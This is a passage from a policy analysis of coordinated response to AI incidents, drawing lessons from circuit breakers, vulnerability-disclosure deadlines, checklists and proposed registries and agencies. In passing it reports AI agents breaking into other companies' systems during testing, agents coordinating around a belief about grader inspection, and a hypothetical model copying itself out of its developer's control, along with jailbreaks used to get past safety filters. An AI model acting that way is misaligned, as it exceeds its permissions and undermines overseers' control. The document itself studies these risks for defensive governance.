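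A fairer test would compare days when the index's fall just reached 7% with days when it fell slightly less. But between 2013 and early 2021 the index fell by 6% or more on only five days, and the breaker tripped on four of them. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts and thinks it would probably have kept working without them.

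The exchanges have had to reset the trigger several times. In January 1997 they set the first halt at a fall of 350 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 5.4%. By October, when the breaker tripped for the first time, share prices had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5%. Falls of that size had already happened on 11 days since 1945. The exchanges decided this was too sensitive and raised the first trigger to 10%. On 6 May 2010 the market fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without tripping the breaker, so they lowered the first trigger to 7%. A trigger of 50 strange log-ins an hour could go out of date in the same way if a company ran more agents. A trigger set at a multiple of the normal rate would probably last longer.

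### Selling before the doors close

China introduced a circuit breaker with tighter limits on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On Monday 4 January, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. and 7% by 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday it fell 5% within 12 minutes of the opening and, as DW reported, reached 7% one minute after the restart, so trading lasted about 13 minutes that day.

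The regulator suspended the breaker that same Thursday. It denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted that the breaker had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the regulator also blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who see a halt approaching sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer.

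In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared price jumps in contracts on the CSI 300 during the four days the circuit breaker was in force and the ten trading days before it. Jumps are moves too sudden for ordinary volatility to explain. There were 13 in 2,700 minutes without the breaker (0.48%) and ten in 624 minutes with it (1.60%). The researchers also examined an earlier period when the index fell far enough to have tripped a breaker if one had existed, and found that jumps became more likely near the limit only when there was a real breaker.

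This is a better comparison than the American one, but it is based on ten jumps in four days. Jian and colleagues also did not find that further falls or ordinary volatility became more likely near the limit. Chinese shares had lost 45% in three months the previous summer, so investors may have been ready to panic under any rules.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, used more than 30 million observations of individual shares and found that prices tended to fall further as a limit approached. This magnet effect was stronger before the day-long halt than before the 15-minute one. All the observations come from the same four halts on two days. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* examined the same episode and found no magnet effect between the two limits. With so few halts to study, differences in method could easily change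 the result.

The American data cover a longer period. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a breaker. In the model, some investors sell before a halt because they won't be able to react to news during it, and prices must fall further to attract buyers willing to take that risk. The paper then examines trading in contracts on the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2020. As the index neared the trigger, price swings grew faster and faster, as the model had predicted. But markets that have fallen a long way are usually volatile, so the data alone can't show how much volatility the breaker added.

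The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the 7% and 13% triggers do not act as magnets. On all four days with halts in March 2020, the index kept falling after the halt but bottomed out at losses of 8% to 12.2%, short of the second trigger. That is some evidence that the second trigger did not attract prices. It is weaker evidence about the minutes before the first trigger, when Chen and colleagues found the growing swings.

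A similar rush could happen if a developer announced that it would suspend a model for everyone after a third confirmed incident. After the second, customers might hurry to finish their work and check it less carefully. If Xiang and Lu are right about long halts, a pause of a few hours should cause less rushing than an open-ended suspension. The effect would probably be milder than in a stock market, because one customer's rush does not directly make the others worse off.

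### Which trades to cancel

On 6 May 2010, some shares briefly traded for a penny. The exchanges already had rules for cancelling trades at clearly wrong prices. When an event involved five or more companies' shares, they could cancel only trades whose prices were at least 10% off, but they could choose a higher cut-off. That day they chose 60%, so the purchase of a $40 share was cancelled if the buyer had paid $16 but not if the buyer had paid $16.10.

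The exchanges had not made clear how they would choose which trades to cancel, and this added to investors' confusion, according to the *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Uncertainty about cancellations may also have deepened the crash. Trading firms told official investigators that they had worried about cancellations when deciding whether to keep trading, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A firm that bought shares and immediately resold them could end up owing shares it did not have if the exchange cancelled only the purchase. But the firms gave several other reasons for pulling back, including fear that their price data were wrong, so it is unclear how much this one mattered.

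In September 2010, the SEC approved fixed cut-offs for cancelling trades. If an event affected 20 or more companies' shares, exchanges would cancel every trade at least 30% away from a reference price. For five to 19 companies, the figure was 10%. In the largest events, the exchanges would still confer on the period to review and the reference price, so that all of them used the same ones.

Some investors objected that this left too much open. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $30 and somebody then buys it for $25. The exchange would cancel the trade if it measured from $40, since the price is 37.5% lower, but would let it stand if it measured from $30, since the price is only about 17% lower. The exchange BATS replied that the last price before a trade is sometimes a bad guide, so somebody has to choose the reference price. The trading firm Knight preferred broad principles to numerical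 limits, especially when real news had changed a company's value.

The order documents confusion under the old discretionary rules but contains no data from a later crash under the new limits. The broker would have a similar problem if it had to decide which of the agent's customs filings to reverse. Its clients would probably accept an arbitrary test more readily if they saw it before knowing who would lose under it.

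### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Researchers who report a security flaw to the software's maker, as OpenAI did with JFrog, can negotiate a date for publishing the details or impose a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014. Publication lets customers protect themselves but also helps attackers, so the software maker has a strong reason to finish a fix before the details come out.

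| Flaws counted | Share fixed by the deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 154 flaws fixed by February 2015 | 85% | Google (2015) |
| 73 of those, reported and fixed after 1 October 2014 | 95% | Google |
| Project Zero's reports up to January 2020 | 97.7% | Willis (2020) |
| 346 fixed flaws reported from 2019 to 2021 | 84%, and another 10% within a 14-day grace period | Schoen (2022) |

The rise from 85% to 95% overstates the improvement. Google counted only flaws that companies had already fixed. By February 2015, few flaws reported since October had been open for much more than 90 days, so the slowest fixes were not yet in the sample. Schoen's figures also leave out unfixed flaws. Adding the eight that had passed their deadline raises the share of missed deadlines from 5% to about 7%.

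The average time companies took to fix a flaw did fall, from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Schoen suspects that deadlines had become normal across the industry and companies had learned to work with them. He also cautions that the samples are small, that researchers choose which products to examine, and that companies may give Project Zero's reports priority because of the threat of publication. The main weakness is that Project Zero has no comparison group of flaws for which it negotiated dates instead of imposing deadlines.

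Ashish Arora and colleagues compared software flaws before and after publication in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, the software's vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment as it would otherwise be. For example, a company with a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day would take 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the average to 40 days.

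Publication was not random in this study. Somebody may have published a flaw because attackers were already using it, which would have hurried the company anyway. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity and other differences, but they couldn't rule this out completely. They also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas Project Zero mainly relies on the threat of it.

Faster fixes can also be worse. Until 2020, Project Zero published a flaw's details as soon as the software's maker released a fix. It then began waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early. One reason was that companies had been blocking the reported attack without repairing the underlying fault, which its manager, Tim Willis, called "papering over the cracks" in ZDNet's *Google Project Zero shifts to full 90-day disclosures to improve patch uptake*. Project Zero did not publish a count of bad fixes before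 and after the change, so its effect on the quality of fixes is unknown.

A fix also protects nobody until customers install it. A phone's chip maker may finish a fix within 90 days, but the phone's manufacturer still has to build it into an update. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without technical details, so that firms further down the supply chain could prepare. An AI developer could similarly warn customers that it was investigating an agent without revealing how the agent got in.

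### A secret that broke early

Project Zero had extended its deadline only twice by 2020. One extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that affected most of the world's computers. Project Zero reported the first of them to chipmakers on 1 June 2017. A 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August, before an adequate fix was ready. The companies instead agreed to publish together on 9 January 2018.

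The companies almost kept the problem secret until the planned date. In late December, outsiders noticed unusually urgent changes to Linux, an operating system whose programmers work in public, and an engineer at the chipmaker AMD hinted at the reason in a message. The Register, a technology news site, reported the problem on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days earlier than planned. Some smaller cloud providers had heard nothing beforehand and had to improvise. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team.

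Negotiation allowed about seven months for an exceptionally hard repair, and it is difficult to argue that the fixed deadline would have been better. But a secret becomes harder to keep as more firms need to prepare. If each of 20 firms independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. Telling fewer firms reduces that risk but leaves more of them unprepared. A joint schedule for an AI incident should therefore include what everyone will do if the news leaks early.

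### Shorter deadlines now that AI finds flaws

In November 2026 Project Zero stopped negotiating almost entirely. It now publishes details after 90 days whether or not a fix exists, and the limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team is finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and agreeing terms for each had become "unmanageable". Kaplow's model predicts this change, because a rule saves more effort than it takes to set up when there are many cases.

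The other reason is that attackers also have AI. They can use it to work out from a released fix how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, and they are more likely to discover unpublished flaws themselves. Google's *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. This suggests that several people now find the same flaw, although the increase may partly reflect more people sending reports.

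Anthropic is also shortening its deadline, from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, as ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Dettagli sulle vulnerabilità dopo 30 giorni per colpa dell'AI*. Project Zero refuses to vary its dates by severity, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is true, but expected harm also depends on the damage, so Anthropic's approach seems better in principle. Project Zero's has the practical advantage that nobody can delay publication by disputing a rating.

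Software makers warned Project Zero that an abrupt change would expose flaws they had not yet fixed, and that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix Project Zero's discoveries before more dangerous flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that some might stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that software maintainers will burn out. The old figures give these warnings some support, since only Linux, of the eight companies and projects that Schoen lists separately, took less than 30 days on average to fix flaws. Those averages may be a poor guide to 2028 because AI can now also help write fixes. No fix rates under the new policy exist yet.

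### Checklists in a simulated operating room

Alexander Arriaga and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the ideal test in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013). Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals handled 106 simulated crises, such as a severe allergic reaction or a cardiac arrest. Each team had access to written checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23% of the critical steps from memory and 6% with the checklists, and every team did better with the checklists.

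Because each team worked both with and without a checklist, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. But the teams knew when they had a checklist, and the researchers scored them on the kinds of steps the checklists contained. The trial involved no real patients, so it did not measure survival.

Benefits in a simulator may not carry over to ordinary hospitals. When Ontario encouraged its hospitals to adopt a different checklist, for routine use in every operation, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals. In 2014 they reported that the death rate had fallen from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff may have filled in the checklist without changing how they worked.

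A crisis checklist still requires discussion, because the surgeon and the anaesthetist have to agree on what is wrong with the patient before they can use the list to check what to do. A checklist would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 if it had listed communication between separate runs as a reason to stop. Otherwise, they would again have had to rely on their own judgment.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

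In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had students play a cooperation game for real money in groups of ten. If a group contributed too little, all its members suffered a large loss. Before contributing, players could propose a target and make nonbinding pledges. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the required amount, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range.

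A simplified version shows why. Suppose ten companies must together supply 150 units of effort, such as staff time for monitoring, or each will lose $15m. A unit costs $1m. If the others have supplied 149, a company will spend $1m on the last unit to avoid losing $15m. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth $1.5m to all ten companies together but only $0.15m to the company that pays for it, so no company will spend the $1m.

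Mengesha applies these experiments to AI safety and attributes the collapse to uncertainty about either the threshold or its consequences. The 2012 experiment supports only the threshold explanation, because players who knew the threshold but not the size of the loss still cooperated. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

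AI developers do not know how many ignored warnings would lead to a disaster, so on this evidence non-binding pledges may achieve little. They could agree on a visible rule, such as suspending any model that breaks into another company's systems, and attach a penalty to violating it. Each developer would then face a definite loss at a known point, even though the real danger point remained uncertain. We can only guess whether this would work, because the evidence comes from games in which students had a few euros at stake and no competitors or lawyers.

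### Exercises

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists spent four hours discussing a simulated attack on an AI system, according to CISA. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and from agencies including the FBI and the NSA. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the agency's playbook.

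These exercises had useful aims, such as finding gaps in companies' plans and information sharing. But CISA's account includes no response times or errors, and no group worked without the draft. The agency could have borrowed the operating-room design. Fifty people would make ten teams of five, and each team could handle one incident with the playbook and one without, in random order. Including some false alarms would also show whether the playbook led people to shut down systems needlessly.

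An exercise can expose conflicting plans even without a comparison group. While preparing for an industry-wide test in June 2019, US stock exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen differently the morning after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it successfully that September. Developers and deployers with separate restart plans might find similar conflicts.

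In a simulated earthquake exercise with Israeli and Jordanian participants, searchers found 95.45% of casualties when they used social media and 86.36% when they did not. Those percentages would fit 21 and 19 people out of 22. Separately, experts from the two countries wrote a joint procedure for using social media in a shared disaster, which Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, recalls they built by structured consensus. The exercise did not compare a joint procedure with improvised cooperation, so the gain of nine percentage points is no evidence for the procedure.

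Simon distinguishes how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true, and this applies to responders as well as to the AI agents he studied. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised around the mistaken idea that a grader would inspect their transcripts. A call between the freight company and the developer could likewise end in quick, unanimous agreement on a false account of the incident.

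### Speed, accuracy or neither

| Evidence | What it measured | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| CME's manual halts | Delay after the automatic trigger | Speed |
| Other research on circuit breakers | Price swings and selling | Neither |
| Cancelled trades of May 2010 | Nothing directly; firms reported confusion | Neither |
| Project Zero's deadlines and Arora's study | Time until a fix | Speed |
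| Crisis checklists | Critical steps missed | Accuracy of actions |
| Threshold games | Willingness to contribute | Neither |
| CISA's exercises | No published measurements | Neither |
| Israeli-Jordanian exercise | Casualties found | Completeness of a search, but not the joint procedure |

The case for speed is moderately good. Arora's study and Project Zero's record both suggest that companies repair flaws sooner under pressure from public disclosure, though neither is a controlled experiment. Both concern repairs that take weeks, however, and only CME's measurement covers the first minutes of an emergency.

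The checklist trial is the strongest study on accuracy, but it tested only whether teams took the right steps in a genuine crisis. None of these studies compared how often people responded to false alarms when they followed a rule and when they talked first. The March 2020 halts come closest to raising that question. The circuit breaker worked perfectly all four times, but if Chen is right that the market would have been fine without the halts, it may not have been needed.

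## Proposals for joint AI response

CISA tried out its draft playbook with people, but most other proposals for joint response are untested, so their value depends on the arguments behind them. Gekker and colleagues rank incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness in their agenda for AI security, a ranking that reflects their opinion about what would work.

### Filing plans before an incident

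Mengesha expects that in a crisis, AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies will either have their most important conversations for the first time or act without knowing how the others reason. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating membership would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Each relevant organisation would file a plan for each scenario, stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside.

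All the plans would follow one format, so the authority could compare them and point out gaps and overlaps. Suppose one scenario were the freight incident. The freight company plans to ask the developer to suspend the agent. The developer plans to suspend it once the owner of the affected system confirms a break-in. The broker plans to confirm nothing until it has seen the developer's logs, which the developer's lawyers will release only after a confirmed break-in. Each plan is reasonable alone, but together they leave the agent running. US stock exchanges found a similar conflict in their reopening plans while preparing for a joint test. With a registry, the authority would check for such conflicts routinely.

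The registry would prescribe very little, because each organisation would choose its own triggers and responses. Mengesha thinks that disclosing them may be enough to improve coordination substantially, even without legal commitments. Critics could object that the filings would be cheap talk, because an organisation risks nothing by filing a plan and may never honour it. Mengesha accepts that some might file plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. Governments could discourage this by rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. A filer could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it did nothing.

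The bond would have to exceed the cost of suspending the model, and by a wider margin if the authority might not notice that the developer had ignored a trigger. But the developer also writes the trigger, and could avoid risking the bond by choosing one that will almost never occur, such as "confirmed catastrophic harm". The authority would therefore have to judge whether each trigger would occur early enough to be useful.

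Filings could also help attackers, who could stay just below any trigger they knew about. Mengesha would let the public see the scenarios but restrict the plans to the authority and the organisations concerned. A single theft from the registry could still expose everyone's triggers. Companies could leave the exact numbers out, and the filings would still reveal the deadlock in the freight example.

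Companies may resist even this, because vagueness gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a written trigger limits what their managers can decide later. Mengesha also warns that filers might mistake a completed plan for real preparation, and that companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios in their own favor. A minimal version would need only some scenarios, willing filers, a reviewer and regular exercises, and could start in one country. That seems simple enough to try, and the number of conflicts it uncovered would be a useful first measurement.

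*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes settling more of the response itself in advance. National coordinators such as the EU AI Office would work with groups that keep agreed playbooks for isolating networks and revoking access. The playbooks would also specify when to refer extreme cases to the National Security Council in Washington. Isolation and revocation are usually easy to reverse, so the act-first test gives some support to agreeing on them in advance.

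### Writing one procedure together

Simon proposes that the responders write a single procedure by consensus, and cites as precedent the one that Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders wrote together. He points out that OpenAI could redact the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, that the most detailed records remain sealed, and that OpenAI wrote its disclosure framework for itself. A joint procedure would include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence, and agreed terms for independent investigators' access to it. Simon has also argued that very large cyberattacks need a designated coordinating authority.

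People are probably more likely to follow a procedure they helped to write, and each organisation knows about obstacles that the others don't. But earthquake responders on both sides of a border want much the same thing, whereas an AI developer might accept only a definition of "reportable" narrow enough to place little burden on it. The need for consensus would push the text towards what the most reluctant party would sign. Future victims would also be absent from the drafting. Nobody could have invited the broker, so some other body would have to speak for firms like it.

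### Putting an agency in charge

Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a highly capable model to the public. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary, and could later investigate the cause and order changes at every relevant developer.

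Ortega prefers this definition because staff could apply it under pressure. If a developer learned that somebody would use its model to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant, staff using the OECD's definition of a serious hazard would have to decide whether serious harm "could plausibly" follow, perhaps with no expert on water systems on call. Checking the event against a written claim should be easier. But developers could reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests the agency might review each case and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim would require much of the judgment the definition was meant to avoid.

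Ortega works through an imaginary attack on an electricity grid. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to particular people) against the grid's employees. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that its safeguards would resist jailbreaks. Six hours later, the developer phones the agency, describes the attack, passes on what it knows about the attacker and reports that it has blocked the attacker's internet addresses. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet happened, helps protect the employees and gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.

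Twenty days after the report, the agency starts looking for the cause. It learns from the logs that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past a filter. The agency tries variations of the attacker's input to find out which parts mattered, then orders developers to cover spear-phishing in their national security cases and to test future models against similar jailbreaks.

The example is favourable because the attacker has not yet struck and the agency has enough skilled staff. Ortega leaves open whether a real agency would have them. The developer spends six hours studying the attack before anyone warns the grid, although it could have called the grid directly in the first hour. A rule could require the developer to call both the agency and the grid. An agency would add more if the developer didn't know whom to call or if hundreds of companies needed the same warning.

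Ortega supports the proposal mainly by comparing it with existing arrangements in aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms, where companies already report quickly and officials can intervene. On 11 September 2001, for example, US aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first crash. They had authority over every aircraft in it, but no agency can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Ortega leaves such models to later research. The proposal also focuses on models released to the public, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test unless lawmakers had extended it to internal use.

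### Triggers that come before harm

A 24-hour deadline achieves little if it starts too late. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never see that harm. The developer also will not see the result if a user gets help with a weapon and then closes the chat.

Gomez and colleagues propose an international response as soon as an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its model. They argue that a response should begin before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. Under the act-first test, a developer that will never be able to see the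 harm has no reason to wait for verification.

The proposed trigger would start coordination between governments and let them choose how to act. A false alarm would therefore waste officials' time and might embarrass the developer, but it need not shut anything down. Because a false alarm would do so little harm, a fairly sensitive trigger is reasonable.

One weakness of their assessment is that it starts with the question of whether AI was a cause. In the alleged ricin plot, nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI, and the researchers classified the case as needing no international response. A real threat could fail the same test before investigators had established whether AI was involved. However, the framework allows for different levels of confidence about the cause, so governments could accept a lower level for weapons than for lesser harms.

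It can also issue an alert without a full escalation. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was modest, but Gomez and colleagues judged that the incident deserved an alert because an attacker could have done far more.

For harms that do occur, Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* favours thresholds that companies can measure. Those in EU rules for banks and other financial firms include disruption to more than 10% of users, an interruption of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. By contrast, a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall short of SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. Gomez and Machado add that some legal tests are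 impractical in an emergency. For example, an on-call engineer cannot easily decide whether an event infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. They suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand.

### Agreements held ready for a crisis

Governments may not agree on such triggers until something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China makes binding agreement close to impossible for now. They want governments to prepare treaties for quick adoption after a crisis. The treaties would have fixed core obligations and optional parts for different kinds of crisis, and existing institutions would enforce them where possible. Governments would also agree on red lines, such as AI-enabled design of biological weapons, and crossing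 one would activate a protocol.

Proponents of drafting a text in advance cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it, which sped up the final agreement. The example supports preparing a text, but those negotiations still took far longer than an AI incident would allow. It may also be atypical, since successful drafts are easier to remember than unused ones.

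Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that using a prepared agreement would depend on political will. Such an agreement is therefore weaker than a standing principle, because it sets out what governments would do but lets them decide later whether to do it. The researchers' study of Covid-19 suggests how such an agreement could fail. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, blamed one another and put national interests first, and they might do the same after an AI incident with a disputed cause.

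The proposal for domestic emergency powers is closer to a standing principle. Defined triggers would automatically allow a government to demand data and temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to judicial limits and transparency. Officials would still choose which restrictions to impose.

### A permanent place to share secrets

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former US defence official, argues for preparing relationships and shared facts more than particular actions. She describes the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 as a "pickup game", in which the government and industry made up the rules as they went. She proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where security-cleared staff from agencies and AI companies would exchange information every day. Companies would report suspicious usage patterns and what they had learned about their models' dangerous abilities,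 but would not hand over identifiable user logs. Agencies would share intelligence about hostile groups.

This might have helped in June, when an Anthropic employee with a security clearance could have examined whatever evidence officials had that a group linked to China was using the jailbreak. Even with the same facts, the two sides might still have disagreed about the danger, and the question of who had the final say would have remained open.

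Hersman expects the group cleared for access to the centre to stay small and limited to US citizens, so analysts would have to write less secret versions of their work for everyone else. The freight company and a foreign broker would depend on those versions. She would begin with biological threats, because channels for sharing information about cyberattacks are already better developed.

Hersman also wants firewalls to stop officials from using shared information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. It is unclear whether an order like the one in June would count as punitive. Barring such orders could leave officials unable to act on a serious danger they learned of through the centre, while allowing them would give companies a reason to withhold their most worrying findings. One compromise would allow short protective orders based on shared information but no fines.

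### The case for discretion

Some specialists want fewer decisions settled in advance. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. Some of them wanted organisations to plan for plausible incidents before releasing a system. Others preferred to build response capacity gradually, using evidence from actual incidents. They argued that precautionary requirements can be burdensome and speculative, and hard to sustain once opponents call them "overreach". The Future Society itself favours precaution, so it is reporting a view it does not share.

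The July break-in has since given the critics a good example. If Congress had enacted Ortega's proposal in 2025, developers would have spent time and money on national security cases, and the rules would still not have covered the break-in. Safety staff also have less time to investigate anything strange when they are busy complying with a rule that covers the wrong cases.

Thresholds can also become outdated quickly. Ortega notes that OpenAI's rating of its leading models for chemical, biological and nuclear risk rose from low to medium within months. A rule that officials revise once a year will be six months old, on average, when an incident happens. Participants at the meeting raised a similar worry about training, since staff may learn a protocol that new capabilities soon make obsolete. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a review at least once a year and a faster procedure for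 new kinds of risk. It would also help to base triggers on events, such as an agent entering another company's system, because their meaning stays the same from year to year, while the meaning of a capability measure such as a score on a hacking test may change.

False alarms are another reason to leave room for judgment. Mengesha, who favours plans made in advance, accepts that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. An experienced engineer who recognises a harmless alarm can avoid that damage. But judgment can also fail, as it did in June when OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

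Critics of the government's power to halt models worry about officials' discretion, so on this point they are asking for more rules. Hersman says the government's use of this power in June seemed punitive and arbitrary, and thinks trust has suffered. Anthropic proposed a process set out in law.

A company can want freedom for its own engineers and strict limits on officials without contradicting itself, but it needs to explain why its judgment deserves more trust. Developers usually know their systems better than officials do. Officials lose less money when a model goes offline, which makes them less likely to wait too long and more likely to act too soon. A government order can also affect every customer at once, while a developer can often restrict a single account. These differences support stricter conditions for suspending a model for all customers, whoever orders it, and more freedom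 to take small, reversible steps.

### Legal obstacles

If all the leading developers agreed to suspend any model that broke into another company's systems, this might protect the public. But competitors would be agreeing to withhold their products, which is generally suspect under competition law. Even exchanging information can raise concerns. Hersman's article in War on the Rocks cites a 2014 statement by the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for sharing information without breaking competition law. She suggests combining anonymised data inside the centre, so that companies do not share it directly with one another. The Future Society recommends explicit legal protection for sharing safety information. A joint suspension goes further than sharing information and would probably need its own exemption.

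Liability gives companies a reason to say little after an incident. The developer, the software vendor and the deployer can each plausibly blame another, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop them from seeing the data that might show who was at fault. In most countries, a victim has to prove that a particular company was negligent. The European Commission proposed making this easier but withdrew the proposal in early 2025. The broker could therefore have a good claim but no way to prove it, and a developer that gave the broker its logs might be supplying evidence against itself.

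The Future Society suggests that governments consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for some serious incidents. A developer would then have less reason to hide logs that showed carelessness, because it would have to pay either way, but it would still have a reason to hide the incident itself.

Some information is dangerous to share in itself. Hersman warns that if a laboratory discovers its model gives real help with a weapon, passing on the details could break US export-control law and lead to civil or even criminal penalties. Keeping quiet can be legally safer, even when other developers urgently need to know.

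Companies also fear that regulators will punish them for what they report. The Future Society's meeting found no easy solution. Punitive rules discourage disclosure, purely mandatory reporting can produce poor reports written only to comply, and voluntary reporting misses serious harms. Complete immunity would let a company escape punishment by reporting its worst conduct. A narrower law could stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other sources.

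### Protections close to expiry

The United States already has a law that removes some of these obstacles for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers voluntary sharing of defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, the act limits liability and includes safeguards on disclosure, legal privilege and regulatory use. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an antitrust exemption.

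Companies and agencies have used this framework heavily. The US Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). These figures show a fortyfold increase but do not measure how many attacks the information helped to stop.

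The law would cover only part of a joint AI incident. The internet addresses the freight agent logged in from would probably count as threat indicators, but a full transcript of its reasoning might not. A report about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm would be even further from the law's purpose.

The protections are also temporary. The law lapsed twice, first on 30 September 2025, before Congress renewed it in February 2026. That renewal was retroactive, but a lawyer deciding whether to release a log during a lapse could not have counted on it. Congress has since extended the law to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech. Industry groups warn that a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle,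 a new government clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws.

The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A Senate vote to begin debating its own version failed in July, and debate still had not begun by early November. Until Congress passes a long renewal, a contract between a developer and a deployer should specify what the two will still share if the protections lapse.
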